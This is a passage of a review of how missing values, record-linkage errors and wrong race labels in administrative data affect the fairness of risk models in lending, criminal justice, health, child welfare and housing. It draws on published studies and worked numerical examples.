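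If the lender refuses anyone above 25%, who gets a loan depends on the method. In the random case, mean imputation leads the lender to approve all 500 people with a blank, including 260 without a steady job. With the indicator, the lender refuses all 500, including 80 people in C and 160 in D who have steady jobs. With imputation by group, it approves the people with a blank in C and refuses those in D, although their files are otherwise identical.

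### Early experiments on imputation

*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) was among the first studies of how missing values affect fairness. It found that filling in gaps gave analysts a wider choice of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than deleting incomplete rows. Deletion is a problem partly because, as Zhang and Long (2021) explained in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, people with complete files can differ from everyone else. A model trained and checked on complete rows may therefore treat groups alike within those rows but not in the whole population.

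Imputation has its own problems. Zhang and Long, in *Fairness in Missing Data Imputation*, compared methods on three widely used datasets and found that unequal treatment of groups was common. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, derived a formula for when this happens. Suppose gaps occur at random within each group and the analyst fills all of them with the best possible single value. The gap between the groups in the average squared error of the filled values is then

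|(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)² + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

where *p* is a group's share of all the gaps, *m* its average and *V* its variance. The groups can therefore differ because one has more of the gaps, because their averages differ or because one group varies more than the other.

In the lending example, with a steady job coded as 1 and no steady job as 0, the best single value to fill in would be 0.48. It gives errors of 0.262 in C and 0.246 in D, so C is slightly worse off. But the lender can't calculate 0.48, because it is the true average of the 500 missing values. The average of the recorded values is 0.64, and filling that in gives errors of 0.186 in C and 0.298 in D. Ordinary mean imputation favours the group with more complete records, because that group contributes more of the recorded values used in the average.

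Jeong, Wang and Calmon also proved that a model can be fair in training and unfair in use if the software fills gaps in the data differently at the two stages. This could easily happen when a vendor trains a model and an agency runs it without knowing how the vendor filled the gaps. In another proof, they showed that no imputation method works in every case, because in some datasets every method that permits a fair and accurate model of one type prevents a fair and accurate model of another type.

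Later work supports the link between errors in filled-in data and errors in prediction. *FAIM*, a paper from a 2025 machine learning workshop, proves that when a model is trained only on complete data, unequal errors in filled-in values affect whether it is equally accurate across groups. Getzen and colleagues studied missing data in electronic health records in *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023). *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) reports that models differing only in how they handle missing data can perform equally well overall but have different performance gaps between groups. An analyst who chooses a method by overall accuracy could miss these differences.

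### Models that use the gap itself

Jeong, Wang and Calmon proposed avoiding imputation. They trained sets of decision trees that can split on whether a value is missing, and added a penalty for unequal errors. They compared these trees with three existing fairness algorithms, each combined with imputation. Fairness algorithms adjust a model to make its error rates more equal.

For two of the tests, the researchers deleted values from the COMPAS data and from census income data, at a different rate for each race or sex. On COMPAS, the trees were more accurate than the alternatives when the gap in false negative rates was the same. On the census data, the trees roughly tied with one of the older algorithms. No imputation method was best throughout. In the census data, one fairness algorithm did clearly better with mean imputation, while another did slightly better with values copied from similar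 people.

The researchers set the deletion rates so that an ordinary model would have a sizeable difference in errors between the groups. The tests are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they can't be used to estimate how often gaps in real records cause unequal errors.

Their other test used data with real missing answers, from the High School Longitudinal Study, which followed more than 23,000 American students and surveyed their parents. Answers about a second caregiver were missing more often for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students, partly because they were more likely to live with a single parent. The second caregiver's education was missing for 51% of these students and 35.5% of white and Asian students. When predicting mathematics scores, the new trees were the most accurate method if the analyst would accept a larger gap in false negative rates.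 One older algorithm, used with imputation, reduced that gap to about one percentage point, which was smaller than the trees achieved.

Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, tested simpler ways to preserve the information that a value is missing. They proved that imputation can greatly reduce accuracy when missingness predicts the outcome. In the most extreme cases they constructed for the proof, a model that has to meet a fairness limit loses almost 33 percentage points of accuracy, whichever imputation method the analyst uses and however much data there is. The experiments are a better guide to typical losses.

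The experiments deleted values from both the COMPAS data and the census data in three ways: completely at random, depending on observed data, and depending on the missing value itself. They then compared plain imputation with imputation plus missing indicators, using logistic regressions fitted with a fairness algorithm. The two approaches performed about equally well in the first two cases, but indicators were clearly better in the third, mainly in accuracy. The lending example shows why, since in its selective case a blank means that the applicant has no steady job, and plain imputation throws that information away.

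On the school data, indicators helped only marginally with one fairness algorithm and more clearly with another. A more elaborate method, which also changes the weights of the other predictors when a value is missing, was the most accurate with one algorithm but less fair. Feng and colleagues recommend trying several methods on data held back from training. That seems sensible, but an agency can do it only if it has reliable outcome data for each group.

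Indicators can also cause harm. Feng and colleagues point out that people may learn to withhold an unfavourable fact if a blank scores better. A blank can also count against people whose missing fact is favourable. In the random case of the lending example, 80 people in C have a steady job but are refused because most people with a blank are riskier than they are.

A more basic limit for administrative data is that indicators and trees of this kind work only when gaps are marked as missing. They could help with an unanswered survey question but not with an unrecorded hospital stay that shows up as a zero.

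### Damaged loan records

*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, November 2025) compared several kinds of damage in one open dataset of 32,581 loans, of which about 22% had defaulted. After removing incomplete rows, Maurino damaged 30% or 50% of the training data in more than 80 ways, trained ten types of model and tested them on undamaged data. Maurino measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect model.

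Wrong outcome labels reduced performance the most. When Maurino swapped 30% of the labels between default and repayment, every model with published results got worse, and logistic regression's score fell from 0.79 to 0.56. With 50% swapped, it fell to almost zero. That result was inevitable, because swapping half the labels at random removes any information about who defaulted.

Missing predictor values had a much smaller effect, often a positive one. Seven of the nine models with published results improved on average when 30% or 50% of the values in one column were missing. Logistic regression rose from 0.79 to about 0.84, but a neural network fell from 0.67 to nearly zero.

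Maurino suggests that mild damage to the data may improve some models by stopping them from fitting the training data too closely. The gains look suspicious, though, because duplicating half of the rows raised one model's score from 0.83 to 0.97, and copies add no information about borrowers. All the models ran on default settings, so the gains may reflect poor tuning more than any value in bad data. A lender would be wrong to conclude that missing records are harmless.

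The results on swapped labels are easier to believe, and they agree with the theory that errors in the outcome measure are harder to fix than errors in predictors. But Maurino damaged the data evenly across all borrowers and did not compare demographic groups, leaving fairness for future research. In real credit files the damage is unlikely to be even, and a model's average score could barely change while its errors for one group increased.

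### Arrest rates in Harris County

Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of two drug sellers with equal conduct and unequal arrest records. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how much such differences affect the scores that courts use, with records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

They sampled 10,000 people with records from 1992 to 2012 and calculated four risk scores for each. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that predicts new arrests and new violent arrests separately. The other two came from Virginia's pretrial tool and a British scale that predicts reconviction. None of the four uses race as a predictor.

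The researchers then compared Black and white people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average scores were close, with Black people scoring higher by at most 2.8% of a tool's range.

But people with equal arrests may not have committed equal numbers of offences. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by Black people and one in ten by white people. A Black person who commits 20 offences will then have four arrests, while a white person who commits 20 will have two. Comparing people with equal arrests hides this difference, because it pairs the Black person with a white person who has committed 40 offences.

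To correct for this, Zilka and colleagues estimated the offences that did not lead to an arrest. They used a national survey that asks people about their own conduct for drug offences and drink-driving, and one that asks victims about the offender for theft and violence. They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offences. A simulation then assigned the unseen offences to people in the sample, with a higher probability for those with more arrests for the same type of offence. They then matched people again, this time on their estimated offences.

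The tools still used the real records, so the scores stayed the same throughout. Only the choice of whom to compare with whom changed. This table gives the average score gap between Black and white people as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Risk score | Equal arrests | Equal estimated offences | Equal estimated offences, Black arrest rates × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
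| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 | 18.2 |

For the last column, the researchers multiplied the estimated arrest rates for Black people by five. Factors of two and three gave results in between. The national surveys may not match conditions in Harris County, and other research has found that racial gaps in drug arrests vary a lot between places. The researchers acknowledge that a factor of five is artificial, and it also leaves fewer people who can be matched.

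When arrest rates differ, the gap almost inevitably widens in this kind of comparison, so the useful result is the size of the change. For the Public Safety Assessment's general score, the gap widened by 7 to 8 points among men and by about 2 to 4 points among women. This fits the arrest rates, which differ more between Black and white men than between Black and white women.

These estimates changed fairly little when the researchers varied how many of the unseen offences were committed by people with a record, and how closely those offences followed past arrests. The survey data are a bigger concern. People may lie about drug use, victims may misjudge an offender's race, and the surveys leave out people in prison. Many crimes also go unreported, so the real number of unseen offences is probably higher.

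The study is inconclusive for Hispanic people. Their gap with non-Hispanic white people hardly changed, but the victim survey covered too few crimes by Hispanic offenders to give reliable arrest rates for them. The researchers used the white rates for those offences, which removes much of the difference they were looking for. They also had to identify Hispanic people in the court records by surname.

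The effect of these gaps on defendants is also unclear. The general score of the Public Safety Assessment runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point on average. That could matter a great deal to a defendant just below a cut-off and not at all to others. Judges may also ignore the scores. Zilka and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where judges' adoption of a risk tool changed neither incarceration nor crime rates and had no detectable effect on racial disparities in sentencing. Experiments on stored records cannot show how a judge would have responded to a corrected score.

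### Audits with hidden race labels

To compare errors between groups, an auditor has to know each person's group. Many agencies have incomplete records of race, so auditors may recommend the wrong correction. Tomar (2025) tested this in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, using US census survey data from 2018 to 2022.

The models predicted income, employment, public health insurance and whether a person had moved. Each simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four attempts to make it fairer, and a fixed rule chose one. Tomar then hid race and sex labels from the training and correction steps and checked whether the rule still chose the same method. Some runs removed labels at random, while in others people outside the largest group kept their labels only a quarter as often as people in it.

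Losing some of the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. The recommendation changed more often, in 53.8% of cases, when Tomar reran audits that had every label, using a different random seed and sample.

With no labels at all, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, but this figure is also misleading. Without labels, two of the four corrections do nothing and produce the same model as no correction, so the rule often chose between identical models by alphabetical order. Counting identical models as one reduces the figure to 43.7%.

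Despite these results, an agency still needs data on race. Tomar hid the labels from the corrections but used them to measure the errors and choose the winner, and an agency that has never recorded race can't do either. Tomar acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with reruns. The reruns drew new samples of people, while the tests with hidden labels used the same people, so a stricter comparison might show a larger effect of missing labels.

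One of the correction methods in the study sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise false positive and false negative rates. It reduced the gap in error rates between groups defined by race and sex together by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points. Predictions got worse for everybody, not mainly for the worst-off group. Auditors who looked only at the gap would have counted this as an improvement.

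Tomar's reruns would be worth copying in experiments on missing predictors. Feng and colleagues repeated their tests ten times with different splits of the data, as did Jeong, Wang and Calmon, and the repeats give some idea of the noise. Maurino's tables don't compare repeated runs, so it is hard to know which of the smaller gains and losses are real.

### Choosing a realistic pattern

Researchers could make their experiments more realistic by copying the gaps in real records. *Still More Shades of Null* (2024) moves toward this with a benchmark that tests imputation methods under patterns of missing data meant to resemble social settings. Researchers who corrupt names to test record linkage must also choose believable errors. In both cases, they need to know which people are missing which information, but published studies often don't report this.

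Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 studies from 2021 to 2025 that used Dutch data or had an author at a Dutch institution. Two reviewers scored each study on ten questions about bias. The studies did best on describing their samples and missing data, which 23 of the 35 did in at least moderate detail. Many named their imputation method, but few checked how it affected the model's performance.

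None of the 35 papers considered whether missing data or exclusions affected some groups more than others. Thirty did not mention characteristics such as ethnicity, disability or migration background. Some authors may have checked without reporting it, and the search covered only the first 100 or 200 Google Scholar results in each round. Still, a wider search is unlikely to reverse a result of zero out of 35.

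An experimenter who wants to simulate gaps in Dutch health records could therefore learn from these studies how much data is missing, but would have to guess whether the gaps are more common among, say, Moroccan or Surinamese patients. Altamirano and colleagues also found that only two of the models were in use in a clinic or public health service, so there was little opportunity to observe how staff acted on the predictions.

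## Studies that check records against a better source

An experimenter who wants to delete entries in a realistic pattern has to know how often entries are missing from real files, and for whom. This requires checking the files against a more reliable source. The UK Biobank blood tests provided one for diagnoses. To check record linkage, researchers can have people compare files by hand, or use a register whose staff have confirmed each patient's identity. These sources cover few places, and some contain errors.

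### How software links two files

If two files share no identity number, software has to match them by names, birth dates and similar details. A common method, which the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969, uses two probabilities for each detail: *m*, the chance that it agrees when both files belong to the same person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to a total called the match weight. Disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is negative, and a missing detail usually adds nothing. The software links the files if the match weight passes a threshold.

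The probabilities below for birth date and sex are from *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017), which used them to link English hospital records. The probabilities for names are hypothetical.

| Detail | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forename | 90% | 1% | +6.5 | −3.3 |
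| Surname | 90% | 0.1% | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Day of birth | 95% | 3.2% | +4.9 | −4.3 |
| Month of birth | 94% | 8.3% | +3.5 | −3.9 |
| Year of birth | 91% | 5% | +4.2 | −3.4 |
| Sex | 90% | 50% | +0.8 | −2.3 |

Suppose a hospital has a file for Maria Gonzalez and a housing agency has one for Maria Gonzales, with the same sex and birth date. If every detail agreed, the match weight would be 29.7. The misspelt surname reduces it to 16.6, so with a threshold of 20 the software leaves the files separate. A threshold low enough to link them would also wrongly link a Maria Gonzalez and a Maria Smith born on the same day, whose files would also get 16.6.

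Many record-matching systems count similar spellings as partial matches. The Jaro–Winkler measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and favours names that begin alike, gives "Gonzalez" and "Gonzales" a score of 0.95. But it gives "Gonzalez Ruiz" and "Ruiz" only 0.44, even though many Spanish speakers have two surnames and a clerk may enter just one, so both entries could refer to the same person.

Some systems also adjust for how common a name is. If 1% of people share a surname, agreement on it adds 6.5 to the match score instead of 9.8. If a clerk then mistypes the day of birth, a true match with an average surname still passes, at 20.6, but one with the common surname fails, at 17.2. A group in which many people share a few surnames can therefore have more missed matches, even if clerks make no more mistakes in its records than in other people's.

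Adding up the weights also assumes that errors in different details are unrelated. In *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017) point out that errors can cluster, for example within a hospital. If one admissions desk often gets both names and birth dates wrong, its patients' records lose points twice for the same problem.

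Records are harder to link for people with few identifying details. The English hospital records contain no names, so linking them depends heavily on the postcode, which adds 16 points, and the NHS number (the national patient number), which adds 16.5. A link required 21.5 points. Someone with neither who goes to a second hospital, where the local patient number is different, can reach only 12, so their files would not be linked even if all their other details were accurate. Homeless people are especially likely to be in this position, since they have no home postcode and their records more often lack an NHS number.

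### Checks in Indiana and England

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, 2026) tested the Fellegi–Sunter method on four Indiana sources: a statewide health network, newborn screening, a county health department and a federal list of deaths. Two reviewers compared each of 62,000 pairs of files by hand, and a third settled the 3.9% on which they disagreed.

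Sensitivity, the share of true matches that the software finds, ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across age groups. Across racial groups, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 in the results section, but the lowest figure in the abstract is 0.85. These ranges combine several databases, so they do not measure the gap between two groups in a single database. Sensitivity also varied by database, and was lower in the newborn records than in the statewide network for Asian, Black and White people alike.

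The comparison by race also covers only part of the data. The list of deaths and the county records do not include race. In the other two databases, a pair counted towards a group only if both records listed that group. In the statewide network, this left 275 Hispanic and 7,483 non-Hispanic pairs out of 15,000. The group figures therefore leave out people with blank or contradictory entries, who probably have more missed matches than others. Barboi also warns that reviewers may misjudge unfamiliar names, in which case the hand-checked answers would share some of the software's errors.

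English hospital data provide a clearer comparison between groups. The national system linked a patient's admissions by fixed rules instead of match weights. Records had to agree on sex and date of birth, and also on the NHS number, the postcode, or the postcode and local patient number. In *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) applied these rules to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units. A specialist register already showed which admissions belonged to the same child, with manual review of doubtful cases.

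The rules missed 4.1% of true matches and made false matches in 0.2% of cases involving different children. After adjustment for age, deprivation and other factors, the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for White children, 2.4 times as high for children in the "Other" ethnic group and 1.35 times as high for Asian children. The odds of a false match were also higher for all three groups. They were about four times as high for Black children, but the analysis included only 82 affected patients, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.8 to 9.4.

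Stricter matching rules usually reduce false matches but increase missed ones. Black children had more false matches and more missed matches, so the errors probably come more from the recorded details than from how strict the rules were. Linkage is not always worse for poorer children, since those from the most deprived areas had slightly lower odds of a missed match than those from the least deprived. A missing postcode tripled the odds of a missed match.

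A 2017 study of general hospital admissions by Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that the fixed rules missed 8.6% of matches in 1998–2003 but only 0.4% in 2010–2015. More complete records are a likely reason, since the NHS number was missing from 44% of records for patients born in 1992 and from 0.7% for those born in 2012. Missed matches were still more common among ethnic minorities and people with no fixed address.

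Adding match weights as an extra step reduced missed matches in every patient group. It also changed estimates of who would return to hospital within a year, which matter for a risk model. Under the fixed rules, the estimated effect on readmission of having no fixed abode was off by 70%, because the system counted some returning patients as new ones. The extra step reduced these distortions for nearly all groups, but not for the small group of patients from outside England.

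Records are harder to link across services than within one. English schools and hospitals share no identity number, so *Linking education and hospital data in England* (Libuy, Harron and colleagues, 2021) matched about 2.3 million pupils by name, postcode and birth date. It linked 94.6% of White pupils and 92.4% of ethnic minority pupils born in 1990/91. For those born in 2004/05, the rates were 98.9% and 97.7%.

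The absolute gap between the linkage rates narrowed from 2.2 to 1.2 percentage points, but the relative gap widened. Minority pupils went from being 1.4 times as likely as White pupils to have no link to being about twice as likely. Some of the unlinked pupils, especially in the older group, had never been to hospital, so these figures overstate the number of missed matches.

A newer version of the data has a larger gap, apparently for a different reason. *Linking population-level education and hospital data in England* (Nguyen, Ramzan and colleagues, 2026) covers 25.3 million people and reports links for 95% of White and 89% of Black pupils. It attributes the differences mainly to opt-outs, which let patients withdraw their health data from uses beyond their own care. Better spelling or software would not recover those records. Pupils in deprived areas were more likely than others to have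 no link, but pupils who received free school meals were a third less likely, so two common measures of poverty have opposite associations with missing links.

### Corrupted names in North Carolina

Records can be linked less accurately for one group because clerks make more errors in its names, or because the same number of errors does more damage to the linkage. Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, tried to separate the two causes. North Carolina's public voter register gives each voter a permanent number, so they could follow voters from year to year and learn how recorded names change. They then altered names in a copy of 848,566 records and tried to link the copy back to the original.

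In one test, the researchers altered the same share of names in every ethnic group, using the kinds of alterations typical of each group. Differences in missed matches between groups were fairly small. In another test, they gave minority groups many more alterations than White voters, and the differences were very large. The table shows the percentages from that test for three linkage methods.

| | Similar spelling | Similar spelling, adjusted for common names | New method |
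|---|---|---|---|
| Missed matches: White | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Missed matches: Black | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| Missed matches: Asian | 56 | 46 | 22 |
| Missed matches: Hispanic | 63 | 52 | 28 |
| Missed matches: Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 78 | 75 | 34 |
| Missed matches: all voters | 11 | 20 | 19 |
| False matches: all voters | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The paper's abstract describes the gaps between groups as false matches, but its results table makes clear that they are missed matches.

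Adjusting for common names narrows the gap between Hispanic and White voters from 60 to 36 points, but more than half of that reduction comes from worse results for White voters. Black voters also have more missed matches after the adjustment, even though their gap with White voters narrows. The comparison isn't quite fair to the adjustment, since Lam and colleagues aimed for a missed-match rate of about 20% with every method and the unadjusted one ended up at 11%. Still, the gaps alone don't show that two of the five groups became worse off.

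The new method describes each forename by features such as its length, its ratio of vowels to consonants and whether it ends in a vowel. It treats forenames with similar features as similar, even when the spelling differs. This lowers the missed-match rate for Hispanic voters to 28%. However, it also links more records of different people whose names have a similar structure, and false matches are nearly eight times as common as with the adjusted method. When alterations were equally common in every group, the false match rate was about 8% with the new method and 1% with the adjusted method.

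In housing, a missed match can leave someone without a home. A false match in child protection could add a stranger's jail time to a parent's file. Lam and colleagues suggest adding more identifying details to the method or having staff check doubtful links.

The figure of 52% for Hispanic voters comes from a stress test, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. The researchers altered 10% of forenames and 10% of surnames. In the actual register, only 0.17% of forenames and 0.67% of surnames differed from one year to the next, and some of those differences were genuine name changes. The researchers also chose how unequal the alterations would be by giving each group a share of a fixed total, so a small group could end up with a very high rate. About 1% of White voters had an altered name, while more than two-thirds of surnames were altered among Indigenous and Pacific Islander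 voters. The test is useful for comparing methods, and its results suggest that the number of errors matters more than their form.

The design probably understates the failures because, to save computing time, the software compared two records only if the birth year, gender and first three letters of the forename agreed. No method could therefore match two records if one had an error in those three letters.

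### How linkage errors change a history

When a missed match splits a person's history across two files, each file looks less serious than the full history. The Calgary study, *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data*, measured how much this matters for shelter use. Staff linked 1,101 profiles by hand, and only 54% of the matches they found had identical names and birth dates. Small differences were mostly typing errors or short forms of a name. The staff thought larger differences often arose because people deliberately gave different details to different services.

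Linking records with the most accurate method raised the average number of shelter stays from 98 per file to 117 per person. Among the 5% who used shelters most, the average rose from 950 to 1,094. A looser method put that group's average at 1,923 because it merged the profiles of different people. A tool that ranks applicants by shelter use would place some people too low if it missed links between their files, and others far too high if it merged their files with someone else's.

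These averages cover everyone, so they do not show whether the errors differ by group. The English studies do, and their gaps are mostly a few percentage points, far smaller than the 40-point gap between hypothetical groups A and B, whose files held 90% and 50% of people's histories. Where identity numbers are good, linkage alone is unlikely to cause differences that large. It could cause more error among homeless people or recent immigrants, but reliable comparisons for these groups are scarce.

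### Criminal records that disagree

A correctly linked file can still contain errors. *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compares official state criminal records for 101 people in New Jersey with two private background checks on each person. One check came from a company regulated under federal consumer reporting law, and the other from an unregulated website. The researchers also interviewed participants about the effects on their lives.

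About 60% of participants had at least one false entry on the regulated check, and 50% had one on the unregulated check. Omissions were even more common, as about 90% of participants had at least one case in the state record that was missing from each private check. The same person could therefore look more dangerous than they were in one respect and less dangerous in another.

Part of the cause is record linkage. States generally identify people by their fingerprints. Private companies usually have only names and birth dates, so they can miss a person's real convictions or add someone else's.

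Another fault is missing case outcomes. If a file lists an arrest but not the dismissal that followed, a reader may assume that the charge is still open or ended in conviction. The omission would not change the score from a tool that counts only arrests, but a tool that counts pending charges would score the person too high. The state's own file can have the same gap if a court never reports how a case ended, so it is more reliable than the private checks but still imperfect.

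Dismissed and sealed charges can also remain in records as outdated entries. Private companies often copy court records in bulk. If a judge later seals a case, the court removes it from public view, but the company may keep selling its old copy, and a landlord who buys a report from that company may still see the case.

The study had 101 participants from one state, enough to show that such errors are common among people with records but too few to compare racial groups reliably. Racial groups are still likely to differ in their exposure to errors, because people with more cases have more entries that can be wrong. If each case had a 10% chance of containing an error, someone with five cases would have a 41% chance of a faulty record. When police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, that group would therefore have more faulty records even if clerks treated every case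 alike.

### Caseworkers' scores and their notes

Courts and hospitals mostly record events, but child welfare agencies also record judgements. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, compared two kinds of judgement at an agency in the American Midwest: standard risk scores and caseworkers' notes on calls, visits and meetings.

The agency used one questionnaire in which parents rated their own attitudes to parenting, and another in which caseworkers rated matters such as family safety and the home environment from −3 to +2. The researchers trained models to predict whether a child would return to the birth parents, using the questionnaire scores, topics that software extracted from the notes, or both.

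The best model that used only scores was right 86% of the time, but it identified 16.7% of the cases where the child did not return. Most children went home, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting that outcome for nearly everyone. A model that used only the notes identified 35.7% of the cases where the child did not return. Randomly predicting "no return" for a fifth of families would have identified 20% of them, and a coin toss would have identified half, but it would also have flagged half of the families whose children went home.

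The notes seem to contain information that the scores leave out, but neither predicted well. The notes covered just 277 families, and only 145 of them had complete scores on the parents' questionnaire, so a few cases could have changed either percentage considerably.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that caseworkers use both the notes and the scores as evidence when they recommend whether a child should go home. A model that predicts the outcome from the notes may therefore be detecting the caseworker's opinion of the family rather than the danger to the child. Moon and colleagues accept that notes reflect the writer's perspective and recommend using the notes to study how agencies work instead of feeding them into another predictive model.

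Scores were missing for several reasons. Some parents refused the questionnaire, and others were in hospital, in jail or impossible to find. In those cases a missing score might indicate higher risk. But caseworkers also skipped the questionnaire when they thought a family needed little help, and sometimes when a family had recently returned and already had scores on file. An indicator for missing scores would treat all these families alike. If parents in one group were more often in jail and parents in another more often had minor needs, a missing score would mean different things in the two groups.

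Standard scores also tend to record a family's situation at fixed points, here the start and end of the service. Caseworkers add notes throughout, so their notes can record a parent losing a flat in May and finding another in July. A risk score from April would miss both events.

### Recorded race

These group comparisons all depend on the race labels in the files. Tomar's simulated audits hid some labels, but real labels can also be wrong, and the gaps in them are not random. Among the English pupils born in 1990/91, 30% of those without a hospital link had no recorded ethnic group, compared with 1.5% of those with a link. Any comparison of linkage rates by ethnicity therefore leaves out much of the unlinked group.

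*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps on a much larger scale. The study linked American primary care records to the race and ethnicity that patients had reported to the Census Bureau. Of 5.86 million patients, 19.3% had no race or ethnicity in their health record. The share was 17.7% for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. These differences could not have been found from the health records alone, because those records don't include the race of the patients for whom it is missing.

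The entries differed for 8% of patients who had one in both sources. Medical practices had recorded two-thirds of these patients as White, but only 15% were White in the Census data. Many of the errors probably come from the forms. Of the multiracial patients listed under one race, 86% were at large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients. Ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the Hispanic patients listed as non-Hispanic. A few practices could therefore correct a good part of the problem by changing their forms.

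The apparent differences in health between racial groups depended on the source of the race labels. The rate of type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders was 1.4 percentage points higher than among White patients when race came from the health records, and 5.5 points higher when it came from the Census data. Because this group is small, people mistakenly recorded as belonging to it can easily outnumber its actual members. Based on the published counts, about four in five of the patients recorded as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander had a different race in the Census data.

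The same thing can happen in an audit of a risk model. Suppose 1,000 White people and 200 Hispanic people have an outcome, and the model misses 20% of the White people and 40% of the Hispanic people. If clerks record 60 randomly chosen Hispanic people as White, the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 19. If they instead record 60 randomly chosen White people as Hispanic, it shrinks to 15, because the 60 misrecorded people make up a larger share of the smaller group.

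Census data are an imperfect standard too. Of 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 Census and a similar Census Bureau survey within about two years, 5.1% had a different race or ethnicity in the two. One person usually answers for a whole household, and people sometimes change how they identify. Some of the 8% disagreement with health records may therefore not be error. Justice records appear worse, probably because staff often decide what to enter. Ouyang and colleagues cite a study that compared such records with Census data and found disagreement for 17% of people in court records and 10% in state prison records.

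In child protection, the person who records a child's race may also recommend whether to remove the child from home. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) compared Michigan investigators' entries with self-reported race in public school records. About 9% of White children and 11% of Black children were listed as a different race in the child protection files, usually "multiracial" or "other".

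The errors may matter even though the two rates are similar. Studies that compare Black and White children often drop everyone with another label, and the dropped children are not typical. In Michigan, they appeared to be at lower risk of future maltreatment than the others.

Baron and colleagues estimated how much this affects the measured disparity in foster care. They compared placement rates for Black and White children who had the same potential for maltreatment if left at home, measured by whether a new investigation would follow within six months. Nobody can observe this outcome for children placed in foster care. But Michigan assigns cases to investigators in rotation, so investigators receive similar cases, and some leave nearly all children at home. Those children's outcomes indicate how many in each group would have had a new investigation if all had been left at home.

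Earlier work with this method found that Black children were more likely to enter foster care than White children with the same potential for maltreatment. Baron and colleagues estimate that errors in the race field hide about 24% of that disparity. Their result shows how much the measured disparity can depend on who records a child's race, though they do not treat self-reported race as definitive. An agency that audited a screening tool with its own race labels, and compared only Black and White children, would leave out the same children.

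## A deployed housing tool: clients without records in Allegheny County

Checks of administrative records usually measure how many entries are wrong or missing, but not whether people get less help as a result. For the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which ranks homeless people in and around Pittsburgh for supported housing, researchers counted how often Black and white applicants had too few records for a reliable score. They also tracked who took a second assessment and who got into a housing programme.

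### The survey that the tool replaced

Until August 2020, the county ranked applicants with the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) survey, the most common tool of its kind in the United States. A worker spent up to 45 minutes asking questions, including whether the applicant had exchanged sex for money, shared a needle or tried to harm anyone. The vendor chose how many points each answer earned and published little about why.

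The survey's scores were only weakly related to what happened to people afterwards. The AHA's technical paper, *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020), reports AUCs of 0.57 to 0.59 for psychiatric admissions, jail bookings and frequent emergency room visits. The centre, at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, built the AHA and was therefore judging a rival product, but few people defend the survey now. *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts objected to how the survey oversimplified people's lives, and that its phase-out began in December 2020.

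Inaccurate answers may be part of the problem. Many people with a jail stay in their county records told the survey worker that they had never been in jail. The survey gave priority to people with more troubles, so denying a jail stay would tend to lower someone's chance of getting housing. The centre saw early signs that these denials were not random, but had not yet analysed them.

Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found that Black single adults averaged 7.5 on the survey and white single adults 8.4, on a scale from 1 to 16. Applicants with equal scores had similar chances of getting into a housing programme. Because of the difference in scores, a smaller share of Black applicants got in (14.5%, compared with 17.6% of white applicants).

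### Records instead of answers

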